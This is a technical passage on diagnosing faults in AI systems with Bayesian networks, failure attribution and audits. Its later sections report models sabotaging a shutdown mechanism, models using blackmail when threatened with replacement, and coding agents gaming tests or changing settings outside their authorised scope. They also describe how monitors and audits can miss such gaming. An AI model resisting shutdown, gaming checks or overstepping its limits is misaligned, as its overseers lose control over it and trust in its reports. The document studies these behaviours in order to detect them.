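| Stale test results (R) | Old results, freshness check | 1 if both are true, otherwise 0 |

The freshness check fails with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%, so R has a prior of 0.69%. If engineers confirm R, there is a 72% chance that the label is missing and a 29% chance that the clock is wrong. An arrow from R to the hidden checks joins the fragment to the rest of the network.

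The network can then drop assumptions built into the tree. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) points out that conditional probabilities can replace the fixed gates. For example, if the freshness check still catches half of the old results when the label is missing, a 1 in its table becomes 0.5.

The independence assumption matters more. In *Efficient Inference on Generalized Fault Diagrams*, Shachter and Bertrand (2013) consider the fault tree too restrictive for most problems because it rigidly assumes independence. Suppose 10% of runs follow an update, and an update raises the chance of keeping old results from 5% to 55% and the chance of a missing label from 1% to 41%. The overall rates are still 10% and 5%, but the two events tend to happen together, so the prior probability of R rises from 0.69% to about 2.5%.

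The priors of the basic events still have to come from somewhere, and they can be surprisingly high for parts that nobody checks. One of Lampis's examples includes a relay in the emergency shutdown of a pump. It fails about once in 1,000 uses, and engineers inspect it once a year, or every 730 uses. Averaged over the year, the chance that it is broken is

1 − (1 − e^(−0.73)) ÷ 0.73 = 0.29

(The thesis gives the value as 0.34, but its formula yields 0.29.) A fallback model that an operator never tests could stay broken for months in the same way.

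### Mining incident records

Records of past incidents can be used to estimate how often each fault occurs, but they often leave out information that a diagnosis needs. Canon's service log shows which parts an engineer ordered, not which part had failed. If engineers ordered a part on 200 visits, and three of the 12 places where the printer uses that part are in the paper module, van Gerwen's method assigns 50 of those visits to the module. An attempt to predict the ordered part from the printers' error logs had very limited success, mainly because the data lacked relevant information. Learning the arrows themselves takes more recorded failures than diagnostic projects usually have.

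For AI agents, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected closed issues (problem reports that developers have dealt with) and merged pull requests (code changes that developers have accepted) from 40 popular Python projects on GitHub. After filtering, partly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, they had 13,602 items. GPT-4.1 had correctly classified 83% of a small labelled test set, so some of these items are probably not faults.

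Two of the researchers then read a random sample of 385 and sorted them into 34 fault types, 12 symptom categories and 12 root cause categories. A fault type is what goes wrong in the software, such as an error in carrying out one of the agent's steps, and a root cause is why it goes wrong, such as inconsistent records of the agent's state. A network could include both, with arrows from root causes to fault types and from fault types to symptoms.

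Infrastructure accounts for 155 faults, including problems with software dependencies and error handling. Another 86 concern the agent's reasoning and control, 67 its context and memory, and 62 its tools and outside services. The most common root causes are mismatched data formats (28%), changes in the outside software that a project depends on (22%), and the complexity of managing state (14%). These percentages are based on 361 cases; as a share of all 385, mismatched data formats would be 26%. The fault types add up to 370 and the symptoms to 352, and the paper does not explain why the totals differ.

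Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 practitioners, who gave the fault types an average relevance of 3.97 out of 5. About 84% said the list covered the faults they had encountered. The survey supports using the list as a checklist for a new network, but it doesn't test the fault frequencies. One respondent wanted a clearer category for output that looks correct but is logically wrong, which is close to what happens when the hidden checks fail.

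### Which way a percentage runs

Of the 26 agent-step errors in the sample, 11 appeared as runtime errors, meaning that the agent's work stopped or crashed partway. That is 42%. But the sample contains 68 runtime errors, and the same 11 cases make up only 16% of them. The first figure is the probability of the symptom given the fault, and the second is the probability of the fault given the symptom. Bayes' rule connects them:

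0.42 × 26 ÷ 68 = 0.16

The next table gives both figures for the five strongest links from fault type to symptom. The totals follow from the counts and percentages that Shah and colleagues report.

| Fault type and symptom | Share of the faults with this symptom | Share of the symptoms from this fault |
|---|---|---|
| Interface display defect, interface error | 10 of 13 (77%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Exception-handling failure, unhandled exception | 18 of 27 (67%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
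| Structured data error, data or validation error | 28 of 46 (61%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| Agent-step error, runtime error | 11 of 26 (42%) | 11 of 68 (16%) |
| Model-call error, runtime error | 10 of 28 (36%) | 10 of 68 (15%) |

The two columns are easy to confuse. Shah and colleagues infer from the 77% in the first row that interface errors frequently come from display defects. Their conclusion is true in their data, but the evidence for it is the 67%. A developer who applied the same reasoning to the fourth row would look in the wrong place about five times out of six.

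A network needs the first column, because the second depends on how common every fault is in the sample. Suppose agent-step errors, relative to all other faults, are four times as common in a company's own system as in the sample. The odds that a runtime error comes from an agent-step error then rise from 11:57 to 44:57, or from a probability of 16% to 44%, while the 42% in the first column stays the same.

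The paper reports how often symptoms traced back to particular root causes, whereas a link strength is the probability that a fault produces a symptom. Of 28 failures to install a dependency, 26 traced back to changes in outside software. Of 24 anomalies in the agent's behaviour, such as repeated steps or lost context, 12 traced back to state management. That 50% is a posterior for these projects, so an operator would be wrong to use it as a link strength. The closest figure to a link strength is 24%, the share of the 51 state-management cases that appeared as behavioural anomalies. The 50% is also imprecise because it is based on only 24 cases, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%.

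### What the incident sample leaves out

Even the first column is only a rough guide to link strengths. Each record has a single symptom label, although one fault can cause several symptoms, so the frequencies may be too low. The sample also contains no healthy runs, so we can't estimate a leak from it. Nobody knows how many runs produced the reports, so the data show which faults people report more often but not how likely each fault is on a given run.

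The larger problem is that bugs reported and repaired in public code differ from the faults in live deployments. Only 37 of the 385 cases come from applications, compared with 234 from frameworks for building agents. Of the 352 symptoms, 60 are failures to build or install software, which a running agent has already got past.

The sample probably underrepresents quiet misbehaviour. It includes only cases in which someone noticed a problem and developers resolved it, and behavioural anomalies, which make up 7% of the symptoms, are easier to miss because they often occur without a crash. Habits that a model learned in training, such as gaming visible tests, are even less likely to appear, because changing an agent framework would not usually remove them. An operator who took priors from this sample would set the probability of gaming close to zero, mainly because of how the cases were selected.

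### Injecting faults

Operators can measure link strengths more directly by introducing a known fault into a test copy of the system and counting the symptoms. The results can also correct an expert's guess. Suppose an engineer expects the hidden checks to fail in 40% of runs with lost task state, and gives that guess the weight of ten observed runs. The team deletes half the requirements in each of 30 test runs, and the checks fail in 18. The combined estimate is (4 + 18) ÷ (10 + 30), or 55%. After adjusting for a 2% leak, the link strength is 0.54.

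Fault injection can't supply priors, because the engineers decide how often each fault occurs. The measured rates may also depend on the pattern of injected faults. Tematelewo simulated blocked rain gauges and found that existing detection methods worked very well when the blocked gauges were scattered at random, but poorly when many neighbouring gauges were blocked together, as could happen after a dust storm. Similarly, link strengths measured by injecting one fault at a time could be unreliable when an update breaks several of an agent's tools at once.

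### When the true fault is not on the list

Suppose the real cause of the coding agent's three alarms is a damaged copy of the repository, a fault that nobody put in the network. With no recent update, the network still gives lost task state 69%, gaming 32% and a changed tool interface 18%. It gives only a 1% chance that none of the three is present, because the leaks would then have to produce all three alarms separately. The posterior probability goes to the wrong causes, and nothing in the output looks unusual. Laskey (2013) notes in *Conflict and Surprise* that a medical system may likewise confidently misdiagnose a patient whose disease it does not include.

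Laskey also shows how large the error can be. In terms of odds,

odds of an unlisted cause after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence under an unlisted cause ÷ chance of the evidence under the model)

The top of the fraction is hard to estimate because nobody knows what an unlisted cause would do. One remedy is to add an "unknown fault" node and guess how often it produces each symptom. *Sequential Diagnosis by Abstraction* (2014) makes a similar guess for broken logic gates, giving each of the two possible outputs a probability of 0.5. Suppose the unknown fault has a prior of 1% and produces each of the three symptoms half the time. The probability of all three appearing is then 0.125, compared with 0.0026 under the model. This gives the unknown fault a posterior of 32%, which is high enough to make an operator look further before retraining anything. But the posterior would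 be 9% if each symptom had a probability of 0.3, and 57% if each had a probability of 0.7.

In *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990) report the same difficulty with MUNIN, a medical network for nerve and muscle disorders. Its builders gave some variables an "other" state and tuned the probabilities on conflicting data until "other" responded as they wanted. The extra states can also greatly increase the computation the network needs, and each one covers only part of the network, while a conflict may involve findings from several parts.

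Jensen and colleagues propose a measure that needs no guess about the unknown fault. It compares the product of the separate probabilities of the findings with their joint probability:

conflict = log₂ [P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₙ) ÷ P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)]

Findings with a common cause should occur together more often than by chance, which makes the conflict negative. A positive conflict means the findings are less likely to occur together than if they were unrelated. Suppose engineers confirm that a tool's interface has changed, yet the monitor shows no spike in tool errors. The model gives "no spike" a probability of 0.919 in general but only 0.094 when the interface has changed. The conflict is therefore log₂ (0.919 ÷ 0.094), or 3.3, which could mean that the error counter is broken.

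The measure helped find a wrong input value in a test on part of MUNIN. Jensen and colleagues entered what was supposed to be a full set of normal findings and got a conflict of 23.3. They traced the conflict to one region of the network, and the model's builder realised he had given them 200 microvolts for a reading that should have been 540. With the correct value, the conflict fell to −1.5.

Small positive values mean much less. Laskey gives an example of a correct model in which the conflict is positive 55% of the time. For a fixed set of findings, a correct model produces a conflict of k or more with a probability of at most 1 in 2ᵏ. That limit is about one in ten for the coding agent's 3.3 and one in ten million for MUNIN's 23.3.

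A rare cause that the model does include can also produce a high conflict value. Jensen and colleagues therefore check whether the findings have multiplied the probability of any listed cause by more than 2 to the power of the conflict value. If so, that cause can explain the conflict.

More seriously, the measure can miss an unlisted fault whose symptoms resemble those of a listed one. The reduced coding-agent model, which leaves out lost task state, wrongly favours gaming when all three alarms go off. The conflict measure is −2.2 in this case, so it doesn't reveal the missing fault. *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction* (2013) gives a medical case in which this measure is negative but a comparison with a less simple model reveals a conflict. The better comparison takes more computation, and a positive result still doesn't prove that the model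 is wrong.

Consistency-based checks don't need a fault list, because they model only correct behaviour. One rule could be that running the same tests on the same code twice, on clean machines, gives the same result. If the results differ, something is wrong with the test runner or a machine, even if the network assigns most of the probability to lost task state.

Tematelewo combined such checks with probabilistic fault detection, and two of the three resulting methods beat the existing ones at finding clusters of blocked gauges. But the faults were simulated, and the rules described rainfall at neighbouring stations, which is easier to describe than good programming. The checks also need a complete list of components. If the list omits the proxy server between the agent and its tools, the method will attribute the proxy's faults to something else.

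## Finding the faulty part of an AI system

Researchers can check a diagnosis against the truth in a driving simulator, because the simulator records where every obstacle is. Antonante and colleagues used one in 2022 to test their methods on Apollo Auto, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Later research has studied other pipelines and teams of language-model agents, where the true fault is much harder to establish.

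### Obstacle detection in a self-driving car

Apollo detects obstacles with a lidar program, a camera program, a radar program and a fusion program that combines their results. Each program produces a list of obstacles. A list can have the wrong number of obstacles, put one in the wrong place, or give one the wrong label, so the four lists have 12 possible faults. Each program also counts as faulty if its list is wrong in any of these ways, which adds four more.

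Four obstacle lists form six pairs, and each pair has three tests, so 18 tests ran every 0.3 seconds. The first test compares the number of obstacles in the area both sensors cover. The second checks that matching obstacles are less than 2.5 metres apart, and the third compares their labels. The counting test is crude because a list that omits one pedestrian and includes another who isn't there still has the right total.

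Antonante and colleagues tried three ways of turning the test results into a diagnosis:

- Integer programming finds the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests. It assumes that a test fails only if something it covers is wrong, and it ignores tests that pass.
- A factor graph, a close relative of a Bayesian network, finds the most probable set of faults. It allows for false alarms and missed faults, and it learns from labelled examples how strongly each test result points to each fault.
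- A graph neural network also learns from labelled examples, but nobody has to specify how faults make tests fail. It relies on new faults resembling those in its training data.

They compared these with two simple rules. One blames everything that a failed test covers. The other uses a trust ranking and blames the lower-ranked of the two sources. Radar ranks as the most reliable, followed by fusion, lidar and camera.

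The data came from ten driving scenarios, including an overturned truck, two turkeys on the road and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck. Antonante and colleagues collected 1,650 sets of test results, trained the methods on 1,320 and compared them on 165:

| Method | All 16 faults | 12 list faults | 4 program faults | Whether any fault is present | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
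| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% | 76.7% | 0.8 ms |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 0.6 ms |
| Trust ranking | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% | 89.1% | 0.1 ms |
| Integer programming | 91.1% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 89.1% | 3.3 ms |
| Blame everything covered | 84.9% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% | 0.1 ms |

The percentages show how often each method was right. (The paper's text gives the factor graph's overall accuracy as 96.72%, but its results table shows that this figure covers only the list faults.)

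The factor graph's lead over the trust ranking is small. Each method made 2,640 judgements, one for each fault in each of the 165 cases, and the factor graph got 24 more right. The trust ranking needs no training and did better on the program faults. Accuracy also overstates how well every method finds faults, because most faults are absent in most cases. The factor graph found only 67% of the faults that were present, although 85% of the faults it reported were real.

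Antonante and colleagues recommend a simple rule for detecting faults and the factor graph for identifying them, because each method did better at that task. The rule, which raises an alarm whenever any test fails, was right 89% of the time about whether a fault was present. The factor graph was right only 77% of the time, because it can treat a failed test as a false alarm.

Linking two successive sets of results raised the factor graph's overall accuracy slightly, to 93.6%. It did more to reduce false alarms. For list faults, the best method's reports were right about 97% of the time, up from about 90%. Integer programming did worse with the linked data, at 89.3%, and it offers no guarantee here. If the 18 tests were ideal, they would always identify up to five simultaneous faults, but if a passed test proves nothing, that number falls to zero.

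Antonante and colleagues used the deer scenario, which was not in the training data, to test whether an alarm would come early enough to matter. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the factor graph's first alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision. At its average speed, the car needed about one second to stop. There were no false alarms, and 93.75% of the factor graph's judgements were right, equivalent to one mistake among the 16 faults. The car hit the deer in these runs, so they show how much warning a driver or braking system would get, not how many crashes the monitor would prevent. Antonante and colleagues planned to test the methods on real driving data.

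### Pipelines without an answer key

Most live systems have no simulator to supply the right answers. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) works without one by checking whether each module behaves consistently when its input changes, using rules called metamorphic relations that define how the output should respond. For example, a program that reads speed signs should give the same speed limit after someone adds artificial fog to the picture.

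SETA works in six steps:

1. Run the pipeline on an image, and record which modules ran and what each one produced.
2. Distort the image and run the pipeline again.
3. Give each module a score of 1 if it obeyed all its rules, and 0 if it broke any.
4. Count the run as a system failure if any module scored 0.
5. For each module, divide the number of failed runs in which it broke a rule by the total number of failed runs. This is its failure contribution.
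6. Divide each failure contribution by the sum of them all, so that the modules' shares add up to 1.

Suppose 40 runs fail, and the object detector breaks a rule in 30 of them and the sign classifier in 20 of them. Their failure contributions are 0.75 and 0.50, so their shares of the blame are 60% and 40%.

The method treats a fault as oversensitivity to distortion, so a module that always gives the same wrong answer gets a perfect score. It also has trouble separating a faulty module from one that received bad input. In the example, both modules broke a rule in at least ten runs, and the classifier may have done so only because the detector gave it the wrong part of the picture.

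The published algorithm makes this worse by adding to a module's count whenever the module runs on one version of the image but not the other. If fog makes the detector miss a speed sign, the sign classifier never runs, and SETA adds to the classifier's count as well as the detector's.

Chowdhury and D'Souza tested SETA on a railway inspection system with one object detector and five classifiers, using images distorted by fog, snow, blur and other effects. Only two of the classifiers ever ran. The detector had the highest score for all ten distortions in the results table. In fog, it scored 0.45, the speed-sign classifier 0.30 and the main-signal classifier 0.10. The scores add up to 0.85 for fog, 1.05 for brightness and only about 0.10 for impulse noise, so they cannot be the shares from step 6, and their ranking is more useful than their values.

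In a second test, SETA estimated the accuracy of three image classifiers from their consistency alone. Each estimate was within two percentage points of the true accuracy. SETA picked a small custom network as the least accurate, but VGG16 was slightly worse (79.8% against 80.0%).

Neither test planted a fault in a known module, so we don't know how often SETA correctly identifies the faulty module. Chowdhury and D'Souza describe it as a proof of concept and acknowledge that its scores measure correlation rather than cause.

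### Tracing a change in the data

SETA has to rerun a system on altered inputs. An operator watching live traffic often starts with less, such as an alert that the data have shifted. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopping site whose model predicts which customers will leave. Page visits from younger users suddenly drop, which could have any of three causes that produce the same alert. The engineer can wait if a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors. The model needs retraining if a competitor's sale has changed how young users behave, and the data pipeline needs repair if someone has changed the data format without telling anyone.

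Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose a map of causes and effects to tell such cases apart. It has three levels of detail:

- A system view shows only the final output of each subsystem, such as the data pipeline or the prediction model. It tells the engineer which team to ask first.
- A subsystem view shows the steps inside one subsystem and the things that affect them, such as parsing errors, out-of-date tables or the model version. A shift that starts here is a software fault or a data problem.
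- An environment view shows conditions in the outside world, such as the age of users or the quality of the service. A shift that starts here is a real change.

The map records how each variable depends on its direct causes. An algorithm then switches these relationships one at a time between last month's version and this month's to measure how much of the shift each one explains.

Suppose half the users were young last month and averaged 16 visits, while older users averaged 4, for an overall average of 10. This month only a quarter are young and they average 12 visits, while older users still average 4, so the overall average has fallen to 6. Changing only the age mix would lower the average by 3 visits, and changing only the visits per age group would lower it by 2. Together they lower it by 4 rather than 5, because the two effects overlap.

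The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a total among several contributors, averages over both orders in which the changes could be made. The age mix accounts for 3 visits if it changes first and 2 if it changes second, for an average of 2.5. The visits per age group account for the remaining 1.5. The mix of users therefore accounts for most of the fall, but the engineer still doesn't know why young users seem to be visiting less. According to the map, the engineer should check the data pipeline before looking for an outside cause.

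This method applies explaining away to a whole company. If a known outside event accounts for the shift, a software fault becomes less likely. The method needs an accurate map and detailed records that connect each decision to the data behind it. Even then, the source of some shifts may be unclear. If the map traces a shift to user activity but no recorded condition explains it, the cause could be an internal fault or an outside condition that nobody recorded.

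The 2025 paper is only a proposal, and Leest and colleagues list controlled experiments and case studies in live systems as work still to do. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes a 2026 follow-up by Leest's group that uses the same kind of map and Shapley values, but gives no figures for how often the method finds the right cause.

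*H-LLM*, a system described in *Self-Healing Machine Learning* (2024), uses a language model to look for the cause of a fault. When a statistical test detects a shift, the language model suggests several possible reasons for the decline in performance, each with a confidence score, and then suggests repairs based on those reasons.

This approach needs no fault list and might suggest a cause that no engineer had considered. But how often the language model suggests a fault may not match how common that fault is in a particular company. If six of ten suggestions name a changed data format, the posterior probability of that cause is not necessarily 60%. The system also starts a diagnosis only after detecting a shift, so it would miss a fault that leaves the monitored data unchanged.

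### Which agent made the mistake, and when

In a multi-agent system, one language model might plan the work, another write the code and a third check it. Failure attribution means finding which agent caused a failure and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced this as a research problem, with a benchmark called Who&When that contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Each log is labelled with the agent and step responsible for the failure.

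*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists three basic methods that came with the benchmark. A language model can read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly split it in two and choose the half that contains the mistake. For a log of 64 steps, the first method takes one reading, the second up to 64, and the third six. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the best reasoning models were generally less than 10% accurate at finding the right step. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

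Faults are hard to find partly because a mistake can happen well before its effects become visible. *AgentTether* (2026) examines 83 failed runs on banking tasks, using a benchmark that lists the actions each task requires. In 78 of them, the agent took a wrong action or left out a required one. The earliest such mistake came a median of four required steps before the final failure, and in one case 26 steps before. Blaming the final failure would have been right in only 16 of the 78 runs. The first mistake was followed by an average of 3.2 more failed checks, so counting failed checks would overstate the number of separate faults.

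These figures treat the first departure from the required actions as the cause. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) uses a similar definition and has its language-model judge find the first point where the agent departed from what an ideal agent would have done. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* instead uses the point where the failure became inevitable. These points can be many steps apart. A coding agent might misread a requirement at step 3, have a chance to notice at step 12, and delete the only copy of the original file at step 20. The first mistake is at step 3, but the failure becomes inevitable at step 20. Scores from benchmarks that use different definitions are therefore hard to compare.

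*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* sorts the newer methods into four families, each with its own assumption about faults and symptoms:

| What the method does | What it has to assume |
|---|---|
| Compares which agents are active in failed and successful runs | The faulty agent is active more often in failed runs |
| Has a language model reason about the log | The log shows the mistake, and the model can recognise it |
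| Trains a model on failures with known causes | New failures resemble the ones in training |
| Changes a step and runs the system again | Nothing else in the new run changes the outcome |

Comparing runs is cheap, but if the planner and the coder take part in every run, they form an ambiguity group.

AgenTracer is an example of the trained approach. Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected failures with known causes by replaying failed runs with changes and by planting faults. They trained a small model on these failures, and it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%, according to the paper's abstract. The usual gain is smaller. Planted faults may also be easier to find than the mistakes agents make on their own.

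ErrorProbe, the system presented in *Towards Self-Improving Error Diagnosis in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026), relies on reasoning instead. It first looks for steps that match known kinds of failure. It then works backwards from the symptom and discards unrelated parts of the log. Finally, three agents called the Strategist, the Investigator and the Arbiter examine the possible errors.

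ErrorProbe also saves patterns for later cases, but only after it has confirmed them by running code and the Arbiter has approved them. The code check is more valuable because the Arbiter may share the Investigator's errors. Li and colleagues report that ErrorProbe was better than earlier methods at identifying both the faulty agent and the faulty step, on two parts of Who&When and on the AgenTracer data. The backward search, the list of failure types and the saved patterns each contributed to the improvement.

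AgentScope, the system in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), is closer to consistency-based diagnosis. It condenses a log into a graph, checks the graph against rules that a correct run should follow, and selects the violation that best explains the final result. The checks rely on a neural model, so they can be wrong. The paper reports substantially better results than earlier methods on Who&When and a new benchmark.

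*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that accuracy depends on how a system represents and navigates the log, as well as on the model that reads it. The paper claims the best result so far for its own method on the algorithm-generated part of Who&When. The claims for AgenTracer, AgentScope and this method come from different comparisons, so they don't show which of the three is best. Newer benchmarks may help to show this, including RootSE, which covers coding agents, and the one Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*.

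Asking which single agent and step caused a failure also assumes that there was only one fault. Some newer methods drop this assumption. *POIROT* (2026), in which agents audit one another, includes a test on a simulated rehabilitation team with seven possible sources of error: three clinical agents, a hardware platform, the patient, a parent and the communication channels. Each can be faulty or sound, which makes 128 combinations, so a random guess would be right less than 0.8% of the time.

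*VerifyMAS* (2026) also allows several agents to share responsibility. It tells its language model not to blame an agent that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless its own action also contributed. This matters for repair because retraining a coding agent won't help if the planner keeps giving it the wrong task.

### When the fault lies outside the agents

A method that must pick a faulty agent will pick one even if all of them worked properly. Stale test results and outdated checks, two of the possible explanations for the failing hidden checks, would not be the coding agent's fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends ruling out the evaluator and the execution environment before blaming an agent. An engineer could run the same agent with last month's test runner. If the visible and hidden test results then agree again, the new test runner is the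 likely cause.

An agent that responds badly to a fault can make the original cause harder to see. Suppose a tool returns the wrong file and the agent then wastes 20 steps trying to use it. Most of the log shows the agent behaving badly, but the tool is still the original cause. Under the judge's instructions in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, a broken environment or a wrong grader remains the cause even if the agent handled it badly.

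Failure attribution also misses faulty runs that were scored as successes, because it begins only when a run is scored as a failure (*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, 2026). Without the hidden checks, every run in which the coding agent gamed the visible tests would be missed for this reason.

An alternative is to monitor every run in progress. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) trains a small model, on healthy runs only, to predict the agent's next step from the content of its output, the language model's uncertainty about its words, and data about the agent's actions. The monitor raises an alarm when the prediction error is large enough. Training the model takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a common type of recurrent neural network.

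The monitor relies on a fault changing the pattern of a run after some point. Like consistency-based diagnosis, it can respond to an unfamiliar fault without identifying it. It could also miss a fault that was already present in the runs that engineers labelled as healthy. For example, if the agent was gaming the tests in those runs, the monitor would treat gaming as normal.

### What operators use today

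No published work appears to apply a Bayesian network of operating conditions, faults and symptoms to a deployed language-model agent. None of the four families of attribution methods includes one. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) groups the methods slightly differently, into structured reasoning about hypotheses, trained models, evidence from other runs, and interventions, but it has no category for such networks either.

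The most closely related system diagnoses ordinary computer failures. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), language-model agents investigate parts of a large IT system, and belief propagation combines their findings. Belief propagation passes probabilities between connected parts of a graph, so evidence about one component can change the estimate for another.

According to the paper, a language model alone is not enough because its conclusions can depend on the order in which it receives the evidence. A Bayesian network with fixed probability tables does not have this problem. However, the paper uses AI agents to investigate faults and does not look for faults in the agents themselves.

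People still do much of the fault-finding themselves. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* reports that many companies use information about the wider system when they monitor machine-learning models, but often without a consistent method. Engineers write rules based on their own judgement, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. They may record their reasons only in chat messages or personal notes.

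*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping an automated diagnosis separate from the final diagnosis, which a person signs. It allows tentative automated labels for minor, temporary failures, and warns that combining several automated readers does not by itself make a diagnosis reliable. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of monitoring and auditing in machine learning and found many designs and prototypes but few tests of long-term use in live systems.

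An operator could still combine the existing tools with a Bayesian network by treating an attribution method as one more monitor. Suppose exactly one agent in a team of four is at fault, and the method selects the right agent 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. The tester received an update last night, so the operator gives it a 60% prior probability of being at fault, the coder 20%, and the planner and reviewer 10% each. The method selects the coder. Bayes' rule gives the tester a probability of 50% and the coder 33%, so the tester is still the first agent to inspect.

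## Telling error from hidden misbehaviour

Finding the agent that made a mistake still leaves open why it made it. Suppose a company tells its coding agent to change files in one project only, and the log shows the agent changing the settings of the test server. The agent has acted outside its authorised scope. At least four explanations fit:

- Inability: the agent can't do the task or loses track of the limit, and strays by accident.
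- Misread instructions: the agent thinks the request to make the tests pass overrides the limit.
- Pursuit of the score: the agent recognises the limit and breaks it anyway, because training rewarded passing tests.
- A lasting hidden aim: the agent pursues some goal of its own across many tasks, such as gaining control of more machines, and its ordinary outputs don't reveal it.

The remedies range from better tools or a clearer prompt to retraining the model or withdrawing it.

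### Running it again with one thing changed

One log rarely separates these explanations, but engineers can replay the situation with one thing changed. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| | State the limit explicitly | Make the forbidden step useless for the score | Give proper access to what the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Little change | Little change | Fewer violations, if the task is now easier |
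| Misread instructions | Violations almost stop | Little change | Little change, unless it also clarifies the limit |
| Pursuit of the score | Fewer violations, if the agent expects a penalty | Violations almost stop | Fewer violations, if the proper route scores as well |
| Hidden aim | Fewer violations, if the agent expects a penalty | Violations continue | Violations continue where they serve the aim |

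Suppose the agent breaks the limit in half of its original runs whichever explanation is true, so the original logs can't separate them. The priors and replay rates here are invented:

| | Prior | Violations with an explicit limit | Violations when they can't affect the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Misread instructions | 40% | 5% | 50% |
| Pursuit of the score | 25% | 40% | 5% |
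| Hidden aim | 5% | 40% | 40% |

Engineers run 20 replays with an explicit limit, and the agent breaks it in eight. The probability that the agent is misreading its instructions, which was the most likely explanation at the start, drops to almost zero. The probability that it is pursuing the score rises to 50%, that it is unable to comply to 40%, and that it has a hidden aim to 10%. The engineers then run 20 replays in which the forbidden step can't affect the score, and the agent takes that step only once. This result raises the probability that the agent is pursuing the score above 99.9%.

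### Does a model that resists shutdown want to survive?

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 did this often, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown. Self-preservation is one possible explanation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested it against a simpler explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*.

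The team built a similar environment. The model requests maths problems one at a time and has to submit all its answers at the end. With the third problem comes a notice that the next request will shut the machine down. The model complies if it makes that request immediately. Looking around the file system first counts as non-compliance, which is stricter than Palisade's measure of successful sabotage. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version:

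| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Statement that shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each.

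The threat of replacement had no effect, though it should have provoked a survival drive if anything could. Moving the shutdown to the end also removed the resistance, even though the team hadn't clarified which instruction took priority. Both results are evidence against self-preservation. They are less useful for distinguishing misread instructions from a strong tendency to finish the task, because removing the conflict would stop the resistance in either case.

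Gemini's written reasoning supports both of those explanations. When it failed to comply after the advance warning, it always wrote that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. In 89% of these cases, it also mentioned the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

A run of 1,000 episodes without a violation is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The result also depends on how the instructions are worded. Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it, and in the DeepMind team's environment they worked less well than the team's own wording. The team concludes that this setting has too many confounders to reveal a survival drive, but it does not rule out a mild preference.

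Some readers disputed what the study had ruled out. One argued that a model may work out that staying switched on helps with almost any goal and still obey an explicit order. A defender of the study replied that a goal taken from the prompt is much less worrying than one the model carries between contexts, because developers can limit a goal from the prompt by adding instructions. The critic thought that a model that rediscovers the value of staying on in every session is about as dangerous as one that always had that aim.

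The critic's point matters most in unforeseen situations, where the prompt contains no explicit exception. Another reader cited an Anthropic experiment in which most models used blackmail when threatened with replacement, even though they had been given no goal that conflicted with the company's. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the setup. The DeepMind result is therefore good evidence about the shutdown puzzle but weak evidence about models in general.

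### What a clean audit is worth

An audit searches a model for misbehaviour before or during deployment. Suppose there is a 10% prior probability that a model has a hidden aim, and the audit wrongly accuses 5% of sound models. If it catches 90% of hidden aims, the probability that remains after a clean result is

(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 1.2%

If it catches only 30%, the probability is

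(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 7.6%

Both audits may report "no evidence of misalignment", but this result removes most of the suspicion if it comes from the first audit and barely reduces it if it comes from the second. Readers therefore need to know how often an audit would detect misalignment that was present. An alarm from the weaker audit is more informative than a clean result, since it would raise the probability of misalignment from 10% to 40%.

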